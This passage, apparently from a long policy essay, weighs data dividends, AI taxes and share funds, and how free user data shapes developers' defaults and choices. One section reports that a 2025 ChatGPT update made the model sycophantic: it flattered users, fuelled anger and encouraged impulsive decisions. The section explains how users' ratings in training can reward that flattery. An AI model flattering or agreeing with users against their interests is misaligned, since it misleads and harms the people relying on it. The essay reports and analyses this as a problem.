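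Their policy text, *The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023), applies the fee to organisations with more than $10 million in yearly revenue and to foreign providers of any size. Companies owe the fee even if they give their output away. The text limits payments to adults, whereas the essay extends them to every resident.

In return, companies would get a compulsory licence to train on public data without asking the people who made it. It is unclear how much this would change. Raghavan and Schneier say the licence wouldn't override copyright law and would affect nothing "beyond fair use", the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Developers hardly need a licence if training on public posts is fair use. If it isn't, the licence either takes away a right writers now have or fails to protect the developers who paid for it.

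The licence covers only public data, so it wouldn't permit training on Ana's chats, but those chats would affect whether OpenAI owed the fee. A product is exempt only if its developer used only private data whose creators explicitly allowed AI training when they made it. Leaving a default setting alone presumably wouldn't count as explicit permission. The exemption is all or nothing, so a developer that licensed 99% of its data would still owe the full fee and have little reason to license more.

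### Half the stock

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take shares instead of fees. It covers companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. An investor who owned 10% before would then own 5%. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares to promote goals such as workers' welfare and public safety.

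*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. That would be $350 billion a year, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people. Raising the cash would be hard because the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. Since the public would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest any profits they make. Congress could instead spend the money on health care, education or housing rather than send cheques.

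Several others want the public to own part of the industry. According to a summary of the bill, OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. 鲍's *美国版“AI全民红利”？* reports that President Trump has said he is open to the idea, and that a South Korean official has suggested a "citizens' dividend" from AI's excess profits. Tom Steyer, a Californian billionaire, would tax AI by the token and spend the money on education, job training and payments to residents, according to Gadget Review's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*.

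### A tax that companies can avoid

Vincent (2026) responded to Sanders with a plan that ties the tax more closely to data. He assumes that any very capable AI owes much of its ability to the data commons. By this he means shared material such as Wikipedia, open-source code and public posts, and the records people leave when they click and chat. A government would presume that some fraction of the profit from such a system, perhaps half, came from the commons, and would tax that fraction.

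A company could lower its bill by explaining where its model's abilities came from. It would list its data sources, document how it acquired each one and show how heavily it used them in training. It would also run experiments, such as training a model without a given source, to show how much that source mattered. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and companies would have to explain more for more capable models.

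Vincent gives the example of a system that earns $10 billion a year in rents, meaning profits beyond what a company needs to stay in business. With a presumed share of one half, the government would tax $5 billion of those rents. If the company showed that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly fair sources, the taxable amount would fall to $2.5 billion.

Developers can run such experiments on whole sources, but deciding which sources are fair is harder. Vincent wants companies to pay for using people's chats, but OpenAI could argue that it acquired them under its terms of use. If the auditors agreed, OpenAI would lower its tax by using chats by default unless people opt out. Google could likewise point to its licence from Reddit, although the people who wrote the posts got nothing. Vincent hopes for data markets in which creators have enough collective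 power to get paid, and his tax would encourage such markets only if licences like Reddit's earned little or no credit.

He acknowledges that attribution will always be imperfect and that the plan would fail if companies gained control of the auditors. He also wants synthetic data to be subject to the same obligations as the model that produced it. Otherwise developers could train one model on the commons, use it to write new training text, and present that text as their own.

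### What a fee per word would pay today

The AI Dividend is the easiest scheme to calculate, because each person gets the fee per word multiplied by the number of words generated per recipient. Raghavan and Schneier expected "a couple hundred dollars per person" a year. At $0.001 a word, a $200 dividend requires 200,000 generated words per recipient each year, or about 550 a day.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that about 115 million American adults used AI tools in March 2026. There is no good public count of the words they receive. If each receives 1,000 a day, or three or four long answers, the total is 42 trillion words and $42 billion in fees a year. Divided among roughly 270 million adults, that is $156 each. If the government paid children too, everyone would get $124. Both amounts are a little below the 2023 forecast, which would be about right if users received 1,300 words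 a day.

But the fee is far larger than what AI companies charge. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so the fee would be $750. Meta charges $4.25 for that much output from Muse Spark on its standard tier, and OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer who spends $21 a month on Muse Spark would owe about $1,500 if every output token counted towards the fee.

Raghavan and Schneier say that a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text would still be affordable for most uses. That may be true of a 300-word letter to a landlord, which would cost 30 cents, but not of software agents, which write a great deal that nobody reads. Even a chatbot user who receives 1,000 words a day would cost the developer $365 a year in fees. If the developer passed this on, she would pay about $30 a month, but half of users would give up every chatbot in exchange for less than $12 a month.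 Many would leave or ask for shorter answers. If the number of words fell by 90%, the dividend would fall to $16.

Other tax bases give very different results.

| What the government collects each year | Total | For each of 270 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| $0.001 per word, if usage doesn't fall | $42 billion | $156 |
| 10% of the price of those words, at $30 per million tokens | $168 million | $0.62 |
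| 10% of worldwide consumer AI revenue in 2025 ($14.2 billion) | $1.4 billion | $5.26 |
| 5% of a $7 trillion share fund | $350 billion | $1,296 |

The estimate for the tax on prices leaves out software agents, whose output could raise it a lot. The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses and has surely grown since 2025. Even so, an ordinary percentage of today's consumer sales would pay each person only about enough to buy lunch. A dividend of hundreds of dollars would require either a fee far above the price of the product or a claim on the future earnings investors expect from the companies.

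### Small cheques and large ones

Critics made the same point about Newsom's idea. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites Facebook's 2018 revenue in the United States and Canada, about $112 per user, which one writer treated as an upper limit for a dividend. Facebook had to pay its costs out of that revenue, most of which came from advertising.

A small payment can be fair if its purpose is to pay people in proportion to what they contribute. In the earlier invented example, Ana's share would be $12 a year on top of her free chatbot, so a $12 cheque would be exactly what she was owed. The small size of the payment is a much stronger objection when a politician promises that a dividend will reduce inequality or replace wages lost to AI.

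Larger payments can also cause problems, because people come to rely on them. Alaska's cheque was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025, according to Sanders's bill. The California Data Dividends Working Group warned that revenue falls in a recession, when legislators may cut services for the poor to maintain a popular payment. A fund could steady the payments by saving in good years, but if it held only AI shares, its value would still rise and fall with one industry.

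### Would dividends weaken privacy?

The working group feared that a market in personal data would force poor people to sell their privacy to cover basic expenses. An equal dividend avoids this because people get the same payment whether or not they let OpenAI train on their chats.

A data dividend could still lead to more data collection by giving the public a stake in it. If a regulator restricted training and AI companies became less profitable, everyone's dividend would shrink. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) raise this problem about Senator Bernie Sanders's bill in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. They argue that Norway's dependence on the oil companies its wealth fund owns has held the government back from acting on climate change. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect favourable policies in return.

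Senator Sanders's bill partly addresses this by allowing the fund's representatives on company boards to put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit. But whenever doing so reduced profit, they would be voting for a smaller dividend. A fixed-rate tax creates a weaker version of the same temptation, since the government would lose revenue but wouldn't also be a shareholder.

A compulsory licence has a more direct drawback. The hobby blogger whose posts end up in a crawl would get her share of the AI Dividend but lose any say over the use of her public writing. That is a good deal if she minds only about the money, but if she objects to the training, she would be paid for something she never consented to.

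### Paying people who supplied nothing

Equal shares would pay a man who has never been online as much as a plumber who answered questions on a forum for ten years. Raghavan and Schneier reply that AI needs a wide variety of data, so everybody is valuable. That argument is weak for someone who wrote nothing. A better defence is that tracing who contributed what would cost more than it is worth, and that people without accounts can still appear in other people's chats or lose work to a model.

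A fee on output can take money from the people who supply the data. If usage stayed the same and developers passed on the whole fee, an average chatbot user would pay $365 a year and get $156 back, a loss of $209. Someone who never used a chatbot would gain $156. Ana, whose corrections may have improved the model, would be paying the man who has never been online. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objects that consumers would bear the cost of data taxes. That is true of this fee if companies can raise their prices. Sanders's tax on shares would instead fall mainly on existing shareholders.

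People abroad have the opposite problem, because they supplied data and would get nothing. Raghavan and Schneier argue that American data is the most valuable for models that Americans use, and that other countries can charge their own fees. The first claim is doubtful for English text, much of which comes from Britain, India and elsewhere. Local fees would help countries where people use AI heavily. But in a country where the average person received 50 words a day from AI, the dividend would be only about $18 a year, however much its people had written, because the fee depends on how much they use AI.

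Vincent finds a single global fund morally attractive because the data commons crosses borders, but he thinks national funds are more realistic, with treaties that set aside part of the money for global public goods.

### Would an ordinary tax do the same?

Three years after Schneier co-wrote the AI Dividend, he and Nathan Sanders called taxation "the standard way to share private rewards" with society. They favour combining Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use with AI models that public institutions would build and run. They say a tax on AI tokens would have much the same effect as the energy tax.

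If the aim is only to raise money and share it, they are right, and calling the tax a data dividend only adds a reason to support it. A separate data tax is worth the trouble if it makes companies treat data differently. One test is whether a company would owe less if it stopped using people's data without permission.

| Scheme | Would the company owe less? | Does a person's share depend on her data? | Does payment buy a licence? |
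|---|---|---|---|
| Working group's tax | Only if it stored fewer people's data | No | No |
| AI Dividend | Only if it used no public data at all | No | Yes, for public data |
| Sanders's fund | No | No | None in the bill's summary |
| Vincent's 2026 tax | Yes, by degrees | No | No |

Sanders's fund is redistribution. It may be a good way to spread the gains from AI, but it has little to do with what anyone's posts or chats were worth. He justifies it by saying companies took people's creative work, yet a chipmaker would give up half its shares just as a chatbot company would. Half of a chipmaker worth $5 trillion, the value Nathan Sanders and Schneier use for Nvidia in an example, would make up more than a third of the $7 trillion fund.

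Under the working group's plan, the government would tax companies that hold a lot of data and spend the revenue as it does other tax revenue. Of the four proposals, only the AI Dividend has companies pay for permission, so it comes closest to a purchase, with the government selling on everyone's behalf. The price would depend on how much text the model generates, not on how much data was used to train it.

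Vincent's tax charges for the use of data most directly, and it could lead some companies to pay creators to license their material instead of paying the tax. Those payments would probably go to publishers, professionals and organised groups such as data cooperatives. Chatbot users who don't negotiate a licence would still get the same share of the tax as everyone else, but that share would shrink as companies avoided more of the tax.

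## How the bargain shapes developers' choices and public acceptance

AI developers pay nothing extra for most user data, so they have little reason to collect less of it. This affects how they set defaults, how long they keep conversations, and to some extent how their chatbots behave.

### What free data encourages

The invented developer described earlier earns $1 billion a year from the chats of 100 million users. Because those earnings grow much more slowly than the number of users, one more user's chats add only about $1 a year. If serving her costs $36 a year, her data is a poor reason to give her a free chatbot. The developer probably wants her mainly because she might see advertisements or buy a subscription. Free data still rewards developers for having many users, but it probably matters less than advertising or subscriptions.

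The bargain has a stronger influence on defaults. If the developer asked users to opt in to sharing their data for training and only 10% did, it would lose about $206 million a year. Turning sharing on by default avoids most of that loss, and any harm to users' privacy doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

Developers also gain from keeping data for a long time, because storage is cheap and they can't predict which conversations will be useful for a later model. Anthropic's five-year retention period, for example, covers users' feedback as well as the chats it may train on. The longer a company keeps a conversation, the more likely it is to leak, but users bear most of that risk.

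Companies that already own a popular service can start training on its data by changing the terms. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, did this in 2026 with its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub had built its first models from public data and hand-written samples. It then added records of Microsoft employees using Copilot and saw "meaningful improvements", with programmers accepting more of the assistant's suggestions in several languages. In March it announced in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on the sessions of people with personal plans unless they opted out.

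A start-up would have to attract those programmers or pay for similar data, while GitHub only had to give a month's notice. GitHub may share the sessions with Microsoft but says it won't share them with outside AI companies. Naidu notes that regulators are looking at this kind of advantage. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google had broken competition law by using publishers' content for AI, including whether it compensated them suitably. However, OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models without a social network or a search engine, so owning a platform isn't essential.

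### Why businesses get better terms

Companies separate consumers from businesses by plan. For example, sharing is on by default for OpenAI's paid Plus and Pro plans as well as its free one, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. The table also includes Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence and describes its terms in *Data practices built for responsible AI*.

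| Company | Uses content by default | Doesn't use content by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot) | Free, Pro, Pro+ | Business, Enterprise |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu; API |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro, Max, if the user allows it | Claude for Work, Government and Education; API |
| Atlassian | Free, Standard | Premium, Enterprise |

Higher payments from businesses don't explain the difference. If a subscriber pays $240 a year and her chats are worth $1, training on them by default is profitable only if it drives away fewer than one subscriber in 240. A company with 5,000 employees on the same plan would pay $1.2 million for accounts whose data is worth $5,000, which is the same ratio.

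A company is more likely than a consumer to notice the setting and leave. A consumer who notices it can turn it off and stay, which costs the developer only $1. A company's lawyers would notice it, and the company makes one decision for 5,000 people. Its purchasing manager can in effect call a data strike, which consumers find hard to organise.

Atlassian's terms fit this explanation because they treat customers differently even though most are organisations. Since 17 August 2026 it has used customers' content and metadata to improve its products and AI features for everyone. Every customer can turn off the use of content, such as the text of pages and comments. Only customers on the Enterprise plan can refuse the use of what Atlassian calls metadata, such as how complex a page is or phrases that appear in many customers' chatbot prompts. Atlassian removes names, combines the data and leaves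 out rare phrases before using it, so the risk may well be small. But a ten-person firm on the Standard plan still has less say than a bank on the Enterprise plan.

### Feedback that rewards flattery

Free data can also change how a model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please and agree with users even when they are wrong.

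OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update led to sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several measures, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

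The weights given to quality and user approval can change which answer training favors. Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job and sell candles. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Training would then make flattery more likely, even though no user asked for it and nobody at the company wanted it.

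OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off. OpenAI launched the update largely because a small group of ordinary users had tried it and seemed to like it. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. The company has since promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

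In this early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes, so we shouldn't blame thumbs-up ratings alone. But later research helps explain how users' ratings could mislead a developer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic models, as The Decoder reports, and telling them that the answer came from an AI didn't reduce the effect.

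This also makes surveys of what chatbots are worth harder to interpret. If people value a chatbot partly because it takes their side, the amount they would want for giving it up partly reflects something that may be bad for them. *Position* (2026) describes severe cases, in which a user treated a chatbot's ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence for a delusion.

Researchers disagree about how much feedback is to blame for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how feedback could cause it. If the people who compare answers slightly favour agreement, the scoring system learns that bias and training then amplifies it. In the paper's experiments, the size and direction of the bias predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift.

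*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) instead traces sycophancy through every stage of training in models whose developers published the whole process, and finds that most of it arises in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, before the models are trained on preferences. Evidence about pretraining is mixed, however. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one early study found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but the result didn't hold for OpenAI's models.

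Both accounts could be right, since feedback can strengthen a habit that a model already has. We also can't learn much from fully open models about the effect of ChatGPT's private ratings. Either way, I think "users wanted it" is a weak excuse, because developers choose the texts, the examples and the weight they give to a thumbs-up, and they benefit if flattered users come back more often.

### What payment would change

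A developer that had to pay for each person's data would collect less of it. If the invented developer had to pay $2 a year for each user's chats, it would stop at about 46 million users, because each additional user's chats would earn it less than $2. It would pay about $93 million a year, and its earnings from chats would fall by about $74 million. The other 54 million users could still use the chatbot, but the developer would no longer have a reason to train on their chats.

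The payment has this effect only if it depends on how much data the developer uses. An equal dividend paid from a general tax on AI companies wouldn't make any developer turn off a default.

It is less clear that payment would bring the better data that Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues expect. GitHub's experience shows that records of real work can improve a model, but it doesn't test the effect of payment, because the Microsoft employees whose sessions were recorded earned their usual salaries. Their sessions were presumably useful because they were trying to get their own work done. Paying for each session could bring in junk instead.

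Paying people for thumbs-up ratings wouldn't stop chatbots from flattering users either, because people would still be rating what they liked. Payment looks more promising for information that a quick rating can't capture, such as whether Ana's landlord replaced the dishwasher within a month of the chatbot's letter.

### When paid creators lose their customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work and also offers an AI generator that it trains on that work. In this model, making the platform pay for training data raises creators' incomes but can cause them to lose their customers.

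A hypothetical stock-photo site has two photographers and 1,000 customers. A picture that exactly matches what a customer has in mind is worth $40 to her if the weaker photographer took it and $70 if the stronger one did. The further a picture is from what she has in mind, the less it is worth to her. The site's AI generator produces exactly what she has in mind, at a quality worth $55. The site charges the same price for both photographers' pictures and gives each photographer 30% of her own sales. If the law requires payment for training data, the site must also split 30% of its AI revenue equally between them. These figures are scaled up from one of the paper's illustrative cases.

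| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55.00 | $55.00 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
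| Site's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |

If the site doesn't pay for data, it has to keep the weaker photographer in business, because if she leaves, she takes her pictures with her and the generator gets worse. Staying on the site costs her $516, so the site keeps photographs cheap enough for her to sell 49 of them, which just covers her costs.

Once the photographer gets a share of the AI revenue, she stays on the site even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of a photograph to $62.50, which is more than anyone would pay for hers. This is profitable because the site keeps $38.50 when a customer buys an AI picture, but only about $25 from a photograph at the old price. The photographer loses her customers because of the higher price, even though the generator is no better or cheaper than before.

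Both photographers earn much more, and customers pay for most of the difference. The customers' combined gain, after subtracting what they spend, falls from about $6,200 to $280. The site loses about $4,000, so in this example it would pay for data only if legally required to. If the generator improved until its pictures were worth $70, the stronger photographer would lose her last customers too, and both photographers' only income would be their share of the AI revenue.

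The result holds only if customers find the generator easy to use. In this example, the weaker photographer gets customers back if each customer would pay more than about $36 to avoid the effort of writing a good prompt. How the site divides the money matters less. Paying in proportion to quality would give the weaker photographer $5,550 instead of $7,631, without changing prices or sales. But if her pictures also did very little to improve the generator, payment by contribution might not cover her costs.

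A more doubtful assumption is that a photographer who leaves takes her data with her. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that if the site could keep using her old pictures forever, it would have less reason to protect her sales. The model also has only two photographers, so each is hard to replace. A platform with a million translators could lose any one of them with no noticeable effect. Unpaid translators therefore already lack the protection that payment removes in the model, so they have less to lose from being paid.

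Ana has even less to lose because nobody buys her chats, so the model is no argument against paying ordinary users like her. It is a good reason to decide whether a policy for photographers and writers should protect their incomes or their customers, since the same payment can raise their incomes and take away their customers.

The model can't show whether payment improves data, because it treats the quality of each photographer's work as fixed. Photographers would have little reason to take better pictures under an equal split, but some if they were paid by quality. Luo and colleagues leave open whether people who live on training payments would keep producing new work.

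### How people hold back their data

People who dislike the bargain can also stop supplying data. If the retired plumber stopped answering questions on the forum, his ten years of answers would remain in the archive, so the developer would lose almost nothing at first. The loss would grow as new dishwashers came out and nobody explained how to fix them.

Website owners can ask AI crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, but this works only if the crawler's operator respects the request. Publishers who wanted to appear in Google's search results also couldn't stop its search division from training on their pages. If many sites shut crawlers out, platforms with large archives could charge more for licences like Reddit's. OpenAI and Google could afford those more easily than a university laboratory could.

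The simplest response to chatbots is to tell them less. Individuals don't seem to do this consistently, since many of the ChatGPT users in Tran and colleagues' survey had discussed their health with it. Institutions are stricter. After GitHub changed its terms, Washington State University told people not to use personal Copilot plans on university code unless they had turned training off and obtained written approval in advance (*GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*). The university approves only the business licences that it manages itself.

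In that case GitHub loses some data but may sell more business licences, so its customers' caution doesn't necessarily hurt it. But if careful people and institutions withdraw, a developer's remaining data can become less representative, because it comes mostly from people who don't mind their data being used for training or don't know that it is.

### Meta's employees object

Some of the clearest resistance to AI training came from US employees of Meta whose computer use the company began recording in April 2026. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* says that Facebook and Instagram users have long accepted such monitoring as part of the bargain, and that it had become part of working at Meta.

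Meta employees at first could not opt out of software that collected their activity as AI data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. Some kept ignoring the consent request, others found ways to switch the software off, and protesters handed out flyers at several offices, as heise online's *After protests* describes.

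By June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, although its memo didn't explain who would qualify (The Next Web, *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*). The protesters rejected these changes and demanded that Meta scrap the programme. The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

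Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recordings, which included private conversations. This discovery, rather than the petition, was apparently the immediate cause. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) also attributes the pause to the exposed data. According to the University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, Meta said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly. Two months later the programme was still on hold, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back.

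So the protest probably led to the 30-minute pauses, and the leak stopped the recording. It is hard to say which of them led Meta to make any future programme optional. Like Reddit's volunteer moderators, the employees had bargaining power that chatbot users lack, because Meta would have trouble replacing many of them at once.

The employees' salaries didn't make the recording acceptable to them. This case comes from one company, and nobody offered them extra money for the recordings, but it suggests that a developer can't count on payment alone to settle objections about privacy or being replaced.

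### Accepted and acceptable

A practice is legitimate in a descriptive sense if people accept it as rightful, which surveys and behaviour can help measure. It is legitimate in a normative sense if they have good reason to accept it, which requires an argument about fairness and consent. The two can differ, since a village might accept a corrupt judge because nobody knows he takes bribes, or strongly dislike an honest one because he ruled against a local hero.

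AI training may lack even descriptive legitimacy. Only 7% of the German Meta users in the noyb survey wanted the company to train on their data, yet huge numbers of people still use Meta's services. They may be putting up with the training without thinking it rightful. Many of the users whose comments appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) also believed that developers make chatbots flatter people on purpose to keep them engaged. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't support that belief, but people who distrust a company may not believe its explanation.

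Wider acceptance wouldn't necessarily justify training AI on users' conversations. Even if a dividend made people happy with it, a user who had never heard of the default setting that allows it still wouldn't have agreed to it. Conversely, training on carefully anonymised recipe requests might be justified but unpopular, because people imagine strangers reading their private conversations.

### When discontent changes policy

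Developers respond quickly when users dislike the product. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model three days after fully releasing it. Complaints about training on user data have had less effect, probably because the people who make them usually keep using the chatbot, while people who dislike the chatbot itself may leave.

Naidu reports that after Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI tools to personalise advertisements, 36 civil society groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the plan. Meta went ahead, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. Naidu attributes such differences to regulation and how strictly authorities enforce it. Meta may have had other reasons for excluding those places, but it seems unlikely that it did so simply because Koreans objected more than Americans.

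Discontent seems to change policy mainly when someone can penalize the company for ignoring it, such as a regulator, a large customer or a workforce that is hard to replace. Lawsuits may add to that pressure. Individual users' main recourse is the opt-out setting, and developers have already planned for the few who use it.

A developer could get much better evidence of acceptance by asking every user directly, with equally prominent yes and no buttons. But asking would risk losing the data of everyone who said no, so a developer that gets the data free has little reason to ask.
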